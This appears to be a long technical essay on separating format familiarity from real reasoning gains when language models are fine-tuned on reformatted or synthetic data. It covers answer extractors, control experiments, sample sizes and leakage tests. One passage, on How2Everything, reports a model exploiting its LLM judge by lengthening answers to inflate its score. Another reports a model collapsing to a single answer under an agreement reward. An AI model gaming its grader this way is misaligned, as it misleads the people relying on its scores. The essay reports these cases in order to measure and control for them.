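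The 82% is the share of the gain reported by these extractors that disappears when a different extractor is used on the same text. The 46 comparisons aren't independent, because several extractors often scored the same responses. Three pairs of Qwen models also account for nearly all of the gain. Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks their developers don't use them for, so the result doesn't estimate how much of any published gain is due to format. The remaining 18% isn't necessarily due to better reasoning either, since familiarity with the questions could also make more answers correct.

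The share depends heavily on the conditions:

| Condition | Format share |
|---|---|
| Main result | 82% |
| Including every readable comparison with a gain or loss | 75% |
| Language models read the answers in place of the second extractor | 77% |
| Only the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also looks for letters in the text | 56% |
| One pair on MMLU, with a different prompt | 31% |
| A pair with 32 billion parameters and a different training method | 2% |

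The 32-billion-parameter base model already put nearly every answer in a box when the prompt required one, so training could change little there. The cause of the 31% is less obvious. With that prompt, the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses, compared with 24% for the trained model. Most of the gain came from giving an answer at all, which the method doesn't count as format.

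In another small test, training had moved a Llama model's answers out of the places that the second extractor checks, and the model's score under that extractor fell by 19 points. Among the responses where the extractor found an answer, the trained model was no less accurate than the base model. A second extractor can therefore create an apparent change of its own, so Lyu excluded comparisons where that extractor found answers in far more of one model's responses than the other's.

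### Answer extraction in the two positive studies

The multi-hop results are clearly open to this objection. Scoring depends on finding an answer between the tags, and one model gained 0.41 points on HotpotQA when it was rewarded only for using the tags. Kabra and colleagues used that reward to test how much a model can gain from learning the tags. They did not score the same responses with a second extractor, which would have shown how much of the gain from the synthetic questions came from where the model placed its answers.

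A reward for the tags also can't control for the length of the answer between them. If F1 compares words, as it usually does on these benchmarks, a model that answers "the city of Lyon in France" when the correct answer is "Lyon" scores about 0.3. In three of the four training sets, the answers are short, such as numbers, names or family relationships, so training on them could teach a model to drop the extra words. The increase in correct intermediate answers is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on the tags or the wording of the final answer.

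Familiarity with the answer format is less likely to explain ScaleLogic's gains. In training, the models had to copy a whole statement between tags, whereas the prompts for the eight benchmarks required a boxed answer, so training gave them no practice at the tested format. Rewarding the format alone did not change the average score. Six of the benchmarks are mathematics tests without answer options. On two similar benchmarks, Lyu found almost no format gain, because base and trained models both put at least 96% of their readable answers in a box. In the longest ScaleLogic run, scores rose by an average of 11.8 points on the six mathematics benchmarks and 7.1 on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. If answer placement were the main cause, one would expect the multiple-choice benchmarks to show the larger gain.

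Wang and colleagues don't report how often their models used the box before and after training, or how the scores would change with a second extractor. Training for correct answers could also have made the model use the box more consistently. But before this training, the model already scored 83.9 on MATH-500, so the extractor must have found most of its answers on that benchmark.

The objection is stronger for the fine-tuning control. The model trained on correct proofs scored 9.2 on GPQA, where guessing would give 25. Unless it systematically chose wrong options, it could have given readable answers to only a little more than a third of the questions. Wang and colleagues attribute the 25-point drop in the average score to forgetting of general reasoning, but some of the drop probably occurred because the model stopped following the answer format.

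### How these data differ from reformatted rows

The data in these two studies differ from DataTune's reformatted rows in at least four ways.

| | Multi-hop study | ScaleLogic | DataTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | A program computes the answer from the world it invented | A program builds the proof along with the problem | The source row or GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Verification | The method of generation guarantees the answer | As in the multi-hop study, and a logic solver confirmed 1,000 problems of every kind used | A check by hand for one task found 88% of labels correct |
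| Range of difficulty | 1 to 9 steps in PhantomWiki, 2 to 20 operations in GSM-∞ | From one step up to a chosen maximum, at most 96 | Whatever the source rows provide |
| Likeness to the test | Invented facts in fixed templates, though PhantomWiki questions also require combining articles | Meaningless words; the tests are in mathematics and science | Examples imitate the test items |

These differences may explain the transfer, but none of the experiments isolates them. The training method differs too. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on finished answers, whereas the models in the two later studies wrote their own solutions and received rewards for correct ones. Neither later study used reinforcement learning on reformatted rows, so we don't know whether training on DataTune's examples this way would also lead to transfer.

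The fine-tuning results also don't show that only reinforcement learning can produce transfer. In both studies, the worked solutions were terse, machine-written derivations that go straight to the answer. In ScaleLogic, a model trained on such proofs stated about 7 facts per solution, while the one trained with reinforcement learning stated about 50, trying different routes to the answer. Training on more varied solutions might have worked better. Olmo 3's gain on HumanEval came from ordinary fine-tuning on solutions by Claude, although HumanEval is much closer to the training data than these benchmarks are.

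Correct labels were important in the ScaleLogic controls, which compared correct rewards with rewards that ignored correctness. That difference is much larger than the one between perfect labels and DataTune's, which were 88% correct. Lv and colleagues found that reinforcement learning still worked well with 40% of the rewards reversed, so a 12% error rate might do it little harm, though fine-tuning may be more sensitive.

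The evidence that the kind of problem matters is better. With the richest logic, the gain on the eight benchmarks rose from 1.77 points at a depth of 4 to 10.66 at a depth of 14. Deeper problems also required more training, but more training doesn't always help, even on harder problems. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on another kind of logic puzzle, in which it had to find values that satisfy a list of conditions. The model gained 4.76 points after 66 training steps, and 4.71 after 105 steps on a harder version. Gains from the simplest ScaleLogic problems also levelled off at about two points.

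Wang and colleagues suggest that the richer problems help more because they encourage a systematic search through cases, but this is still an inference. They illustrate it with a problem from MATH-500, which asks how many whole numbers *k* from −500 to 500 give log(*kx*) = 2 log(*x* + 2) exactly one real solution. The untrained model finds the two values of *k* for which the related quadratic equation has a single root, and stops there. The trained model also counts cases where the quadratic has two roots but only one is valid in the original equation. This adds all the negative values of *k* and gives the correct answer, 501. The trained model solved the problem in seven of eight attempts, and the untrained model in none.

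The model may have learned to work like this before it trained on the logic problems. Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode, in which it writes long chains of reasoning before answering, but the researchers trained and tested it with that mode switched off. During training, its responses on the logic problems grew from about 1,700 to 5,600 tokens. Reinforcement learning could have brought back a solution style that the developers had already taught it. That would still improve how the model solves problems without the thinking mode, but the synthetic data would have added less. Comparing the trained model with the original model in thinking mode would help to show how much was new.

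Kabra and colleagues similarly infer that their models learned "knowledge composition", the ability to combine facts over several steps. The models may instead have become better at finding the relevant passage among many. That could explain the gains from PhantomWiki, where each prompt contains 25 articles, but not those from the family questions or the puzzles about lying islanders, which have no articles to search. A general habit of working through a problem before answering could explain all of these gains.

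Kabra and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models on 10,000 of the benchmarks' own training questions, which raised scores more than the synthetic questions did. The largest gain on each benchmark came from its own questions, so differing from the test doesn't seem to be what makes data transfer. Data that resemble a benchmark are still the better choice for a developer who wants the highest score on it, but gains from other data are easier to interpret because there are fewer ways for the score to rise without an improvement in reasoning.

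## How to test whether a gain is format or reasoning

Data that look like the test can still teach a skill, but showing this requires comparing copies of one model trained in different ways. Gandhi and colleagues made some of these comparisons when they trained Mistral-7B on both original and rewritten rows. They used no shuffled labels, second format or control benchmark, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from familiarity with the format. An experiment with five training conditions and three tests would supply the missing comparisons.

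### The training data

Suppose a developer wants to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on four-option word problems, like the one about the baker's rolls. The source dataset contains word problems whose answers are equations, and a language model rewrites 3,000 of its rows as four-option questions. The developer trains four copies of the small model on different versions of these rows and leaves a fifth copy untrained.

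| Condition | What the model reads | What it learns to answer |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Nothing, apart from a few solved examples in the test prompt | |
| Original rows | The baker problem | 4 × 6 − 9 = x |
| Shuffled labels | The problem with four options | A letter drawn at random |
| Correct labels | The problem with four options | B |
| No options | The problem alone | 15 |

Every condition has to use the same 3,000 rows for the same number of training steps. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of rewriting with the effect of selecting rows, as it did with DataTune.

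The shuffled labels must contain no information about the right answers, so on four-option questions about a quarter of them should be correct by chance. Replacing every correct letter with a wrong one would teach the model which option to avoid, and with only two options it would reveal the answer. If the examples include worked solutions, the developer would have to swap whole solutions between problems, not just shuffle the letters, because training on mostly sound reasoning with wrong final answers can preserve most of a gain.

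### The tests

Each copy answers the target benchmark, then the same problems without options, writing the number itself. The control benchmark could be a set of shop bills where the model says whether the total is right. This also requires arithmetic, but no copy has practised yes-or-no questions. The untrained model should score well above guessing (50% here), unlike Olmo 3 on TrueDetective, and still have room to improve.

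Before training, the developer should remove any examples that duplicate items in either benchmark, even in different words. It also helps to test skill with the answer format separately, as Bean and colleagues recommend, for example by giving the model a solved problem and asking only for the matching letter. Their figure of 21.1% for benchmarks that require a specific output format covers structured data formats such as JSON, not ordinary multiple-choice letters. Scoring the responses with a second answer extractor would show how much of the gain comes from where the model puts its answers.

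### What each comparison rules out

| Conditions compared | Test | A clear difference rules out | It could still come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, no fine-tuning | Target | Chance | Format, leaked items or skill |
| Shuffled labels, no fine-tuning | Target | Learning from correct answers | Answer format, question type or a general effect of more training |
| Correct labels, shuffled labels | Target | Answer format as the whole explanation | Leaked items, clues in the wording of the options or skill |
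| Correct labels, original rows | Target | The original rows being enough | Format, or knowledge from the model that rewrote the rows |
| Correct labels, no options | Target | A difference in the problems practised | Answer format, question type or clues in the options |
| Correct labels, no fine-tuning | Same problems without options | Anything that works only with options | Leaked solutions or skill at word problems |
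| Correct labels, no fine-tuning | Control | Leaked target items and practice with the target's format | A general habit, such as writing out more steps, or skill at arithmetic |

A model can learn to pick options by their wording only if the training labels are correct, so the advantage of training on correct rather than shuffled labels includes any gain from these wording clues. That part of the advantage should disappear when the options are removed.

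### A worked example

The accuracies below are invented, and each is the average of several training runs.

| Condition | Target | Same problems without options | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 46% | 40% | 64% |
| Original rows | 49% | 44% | 66% |
| Shuffled labels | 53% | 39% | 63% |
| Correct labels | 62% | 46% | 67% |
| No options | 54% | 50% | 67% |

Training with correct labels raises the target score by 16 points. Shuffled labels, which teach the model nothing about arithmetic, raise it by 7. The part due to format is therefore

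format share = (shuffled labels − no fine-tuning) / (correct labels − no fine-tuning) = (53 − 46) / (62 − 46) = 44%

The copy trained without options provides a second estimate of the effect of format. It gains 8 points on four-option questions, which it has never practised, so practice with options accounts for the other 8 points, or half the gain. The two estimates can differ because random labels may teach a model to guess, which makes the effect of format look too small. Practice with correctly labelled options can also teach clues in the wording, which makes the effect of format look too large.

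Guessing scores 25% on the target and 50% on the control, so we normalize each gain by dividing it by the difference between a perfect score and the guessing score. The normalized gains are 100 × 16/75 = 21.3 points on the target and 100 × 3/50 = 6.0 points on the control.

transfer share = 6.0 / 21.3 = 28%

The shuffled labels did not raise the control score, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the rise.

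That leaves about 28% of the gain, which requires correct labels but does not carry over to the control. Guessing earns almost nothing on the problems without options, so their gain of 6 points is also about 28% of the target's. The gain that remains without options thus seems to carry over to the control, and the unexplained 28% probably depends on the options. If the model had memorised solutions to leaked problems, we would expect a larger gain on the problems without options than on the control. It could still have memorised answer letters, which would be useless without the options.

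These shares are approximate, because the same improvement in arithmetic may raise the score on one test more than on another. A developer should report the table along with the percentages.

### How many items the tests need

The number of items depends on the size of the difference that the developer wants to detect. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula, which for right-or-wrong answers is

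*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) − 2*ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))] / (*p* − *q*)²

*p* and *q* are the two accuracies as fractions, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two models' results on the same items. *z*₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level. *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

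If each model answers its own separate set of items, *ρ* is 0. Near 50% accuracy, detecting a difference of 5 points then takes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 items per arm

Halving the difference to 2.5 points would require four times as many.

Paired comparisons, in which both models answer the same items, need fewer items. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that this works when the models tend to miss the same questions, because hard questions then lower both scores and largely cancel out in the difference. If *ρ* is 0.5, which near 50% accuracy means that one model is right and the other wrong on about a quarter of the items, about 785 items are enough. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15. The saving could be greater for copies of one base model,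 which probably agree more than unrelated models do. Kotawala also warns against counting the variation in only one model's score, which in one example gives 515 items when the correct number is 1,028.

Suppose each test in the invented example has 1,600 items. Without pairing, the 3-point gain on the control has a standard error of 1.7 points, so it could easily be chance. With pairing and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.2 points, and the gain is statistically significant. But the format share of 44% still has a standard error of about 7 percentage points and could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 57%. The transfer share is even less certain. On DataTune's 60-item Python task, a paired test with the same correlation would reliably detect only differences of about 16 points, and the observed gain was 7 points.

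Making seven comparisons also raises the risk of a false positive. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one would be about 30% if the comparisons were independent and none of the differences were real. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, uses a stricter 1% level and a simple rule for paired tests:

smallest detectable difference = 3.42 × √(*d* / *n*)

*d* is the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right. If *d* is 20% and the test has 1,600 items, the smallest detectable difference is 3.8 points.

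Adding test items doesn't reduce every kind of uncertainty. If a test includes several versions of the same question, the answers aren't independent. Miller found that accounting for related questions could triple the standard error. Training the same model twice on the same data can also give different scores, so *PolyRoute* recommends repeating the training with several random seeds when reporting a gain of a few points. These precautions are not yet routine. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

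### Varying the topic of the training data

*How2Everything*, which trained models to write how-to instructions, tested for format learning in a second way besides varying the amount of pretraining. The researchers restricted the training data to a single topic and measured the gain across all 14. They reasoned that if training mainly taught the format, the gain should spread to every topic, whichever one the model was trained on.

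| Topics in the training data | Average gain across all topics | Gain on science | Gain on food and dining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 10.10 | 6.92 | 9.94 |
| Science only | 9.41 | 8.42 | 7.53 |
| Food and dining only | 5.55 | 1.90 | 8.13 |

Training on science data alone gave Qwen3-8B 93% of the full gain, which is compatible with format learning by the researchers' own criterion. Training on food and dining helped much less with science than with its own topic, which is evidence against format learning, although each topic has only 500 items. The larger problem is that broad gains can't distinguish format from skill here, because a general ability to write complete, workable instructions would also spread across topics. Narrow gains could reflect either topic knowledge or a habit that suits one topic.

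The same study shows how much answer length can matter. The reward came from a language model that looked for serious mistakes in each set of instructions. With an added reward for staying close to the reference answer's length, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 38.5 to 48.6. Without it, the score reached 67.0 and the answers grew to about one and a half times the reference length. The researchers treat the extra gain as the model exploiting the judge. If they are right, nearly two-thirds of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. An experiment that scores free text therefore needs to control for length as well as layout.

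The length-controlled model's scores on 12 other benchmarks changed by an average of only 0.06 points, which shows that the training did little harm. But most of these benchmarks test mathematics, programming or science, so they are poor controls for skill at writing instructions.

### Giving each item to one of two copies

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measures the effect of leaked information by deciding at random which model receives it. The experiment uses 2,048 small programming tasks, each with a missing value and four candidates. The correct value is an arbitrary fact in a private list, so no amount of reasoning can identify it. Half of the tasks use Python and half use SQL, a language for querying databases. For each language, Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the facts for one half of that language's tasks, and tested both copies on all of them. The effect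 of exposure is

effect = average over tasks of (accuracy of the exposed copy − accuracy of the unexposed copy)

Comparing exposed and unexposed copies of a model on the same task cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks. Both copies had the same amount of practice with the format, so format can't explain a difference in their scores. The unexposed copies scored about 25%, the level expected from guessing, and exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points for Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B.

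The effect persisted when Singh reworded the tasks, and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the tables and data fields had new names. A leaked fact can therefore keep raising scores after the question has changed, so a gain that survives reformatting, such as removing the options in the arithmetic experiment, does not prove reasoning.

LeakScale can't measure reasoning because its tasks don't require any. The size of the effect also depends on Singh's choices, such as repeating each training record 32 times and running the trained parameters at reduced strength. Singh trained only one copy of each model for each half of a language's tasks, so the error margins don't include variation between training runs.

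A developer could adapt the design to reformatted data by splitting the training rows between two copies of the model, keeping rows that resemble the same test item together. For each test item, the developer would compare the copy trained on the most similar rows with the copy trained on the others. Any advantage for the first copy would come from the close resemblance, while a gain that both copies share would have to come from format or a broader skill.

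### Familiarizing every model first

The adjustment that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied to 56 models led to a general method called train-before-test, in which every model gets the same practice before its test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried it on 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's own training data, tested it, and checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Their measure was Kendall's τ:

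τ = share of model pairs in the same order on both benchmarks − share in the opposite order

The average τ rose from 0.52 without the practice to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore seems to have come from differences in how well each model was prepared for each test.

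But the models practised on up to 50,000 examples, with up to five passes through them, which is enough to teach a skill as well as a format. Zhang and colleagues say that they compare the models' potential after training, not their existing performance. They also found that how well base models predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning was a good guide to their benchmark rankings afterwards (τ = 0.78), and they take this as evidence that the rankings reflect something already in the models. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the practice taught only familiarity, since a better base model may also learn more from the same examples.

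*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* describes a version for benchmarks with no training set. The model first trains on just one labelled example, using reinforcement learning. It then trains on the test questions without their answers, writing 32 responses to each and receiving a reward for those that match the most common answer. This method was more stable than fine-tuning. The score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the choice of fine-tuning data, but by less than one point depending on the choice of the single example.

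The labelled example can be essential. On a benchmark of clinical diagnosis, a small Qwen model trained without it learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because the reward required only that its answers match each other. Majority voting is also unsuitable for programming tasks, because two correct programs seldom match.

Outside the Qwen family, the practice also shrank the lead of fine-tuned models over their base models. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B originally led its base model by 49.4 points on MATH-500, where the base model scored 0.6. After both models were given the practice, the lead was 5.8 points. The researchers conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity rather than better reasoning.

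However, the practice itself may have taught the base models to reason better. Rewarding agreement with the majority began as a method for improving models without labels, and a model can learn from its own majority answers if it gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. The researchers checked for overfitting by training on half of MATH-500 and testing on the other half, and the scores were almost the same. The models are therefore unlikely to have only fitted particular questions, but the check doesn't rule out better reasoning, which would also carry over to the other half.

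The developer in the arithmetic example could also use the shop bills as a control benchmark, testing the base model on them after giving it the same kind of practice on four-option questions. If its score on the bills stayed at 64% while its target score caught up with the fine-tuned copy's, familiarity with the format would be a good explanation for why the copy lost its lead. If its score on the bills also rose to 67%, the practice would probably have taught the base model some of the same arithmetic, and the lost lead would not show that the reformatted rows had taught only format.
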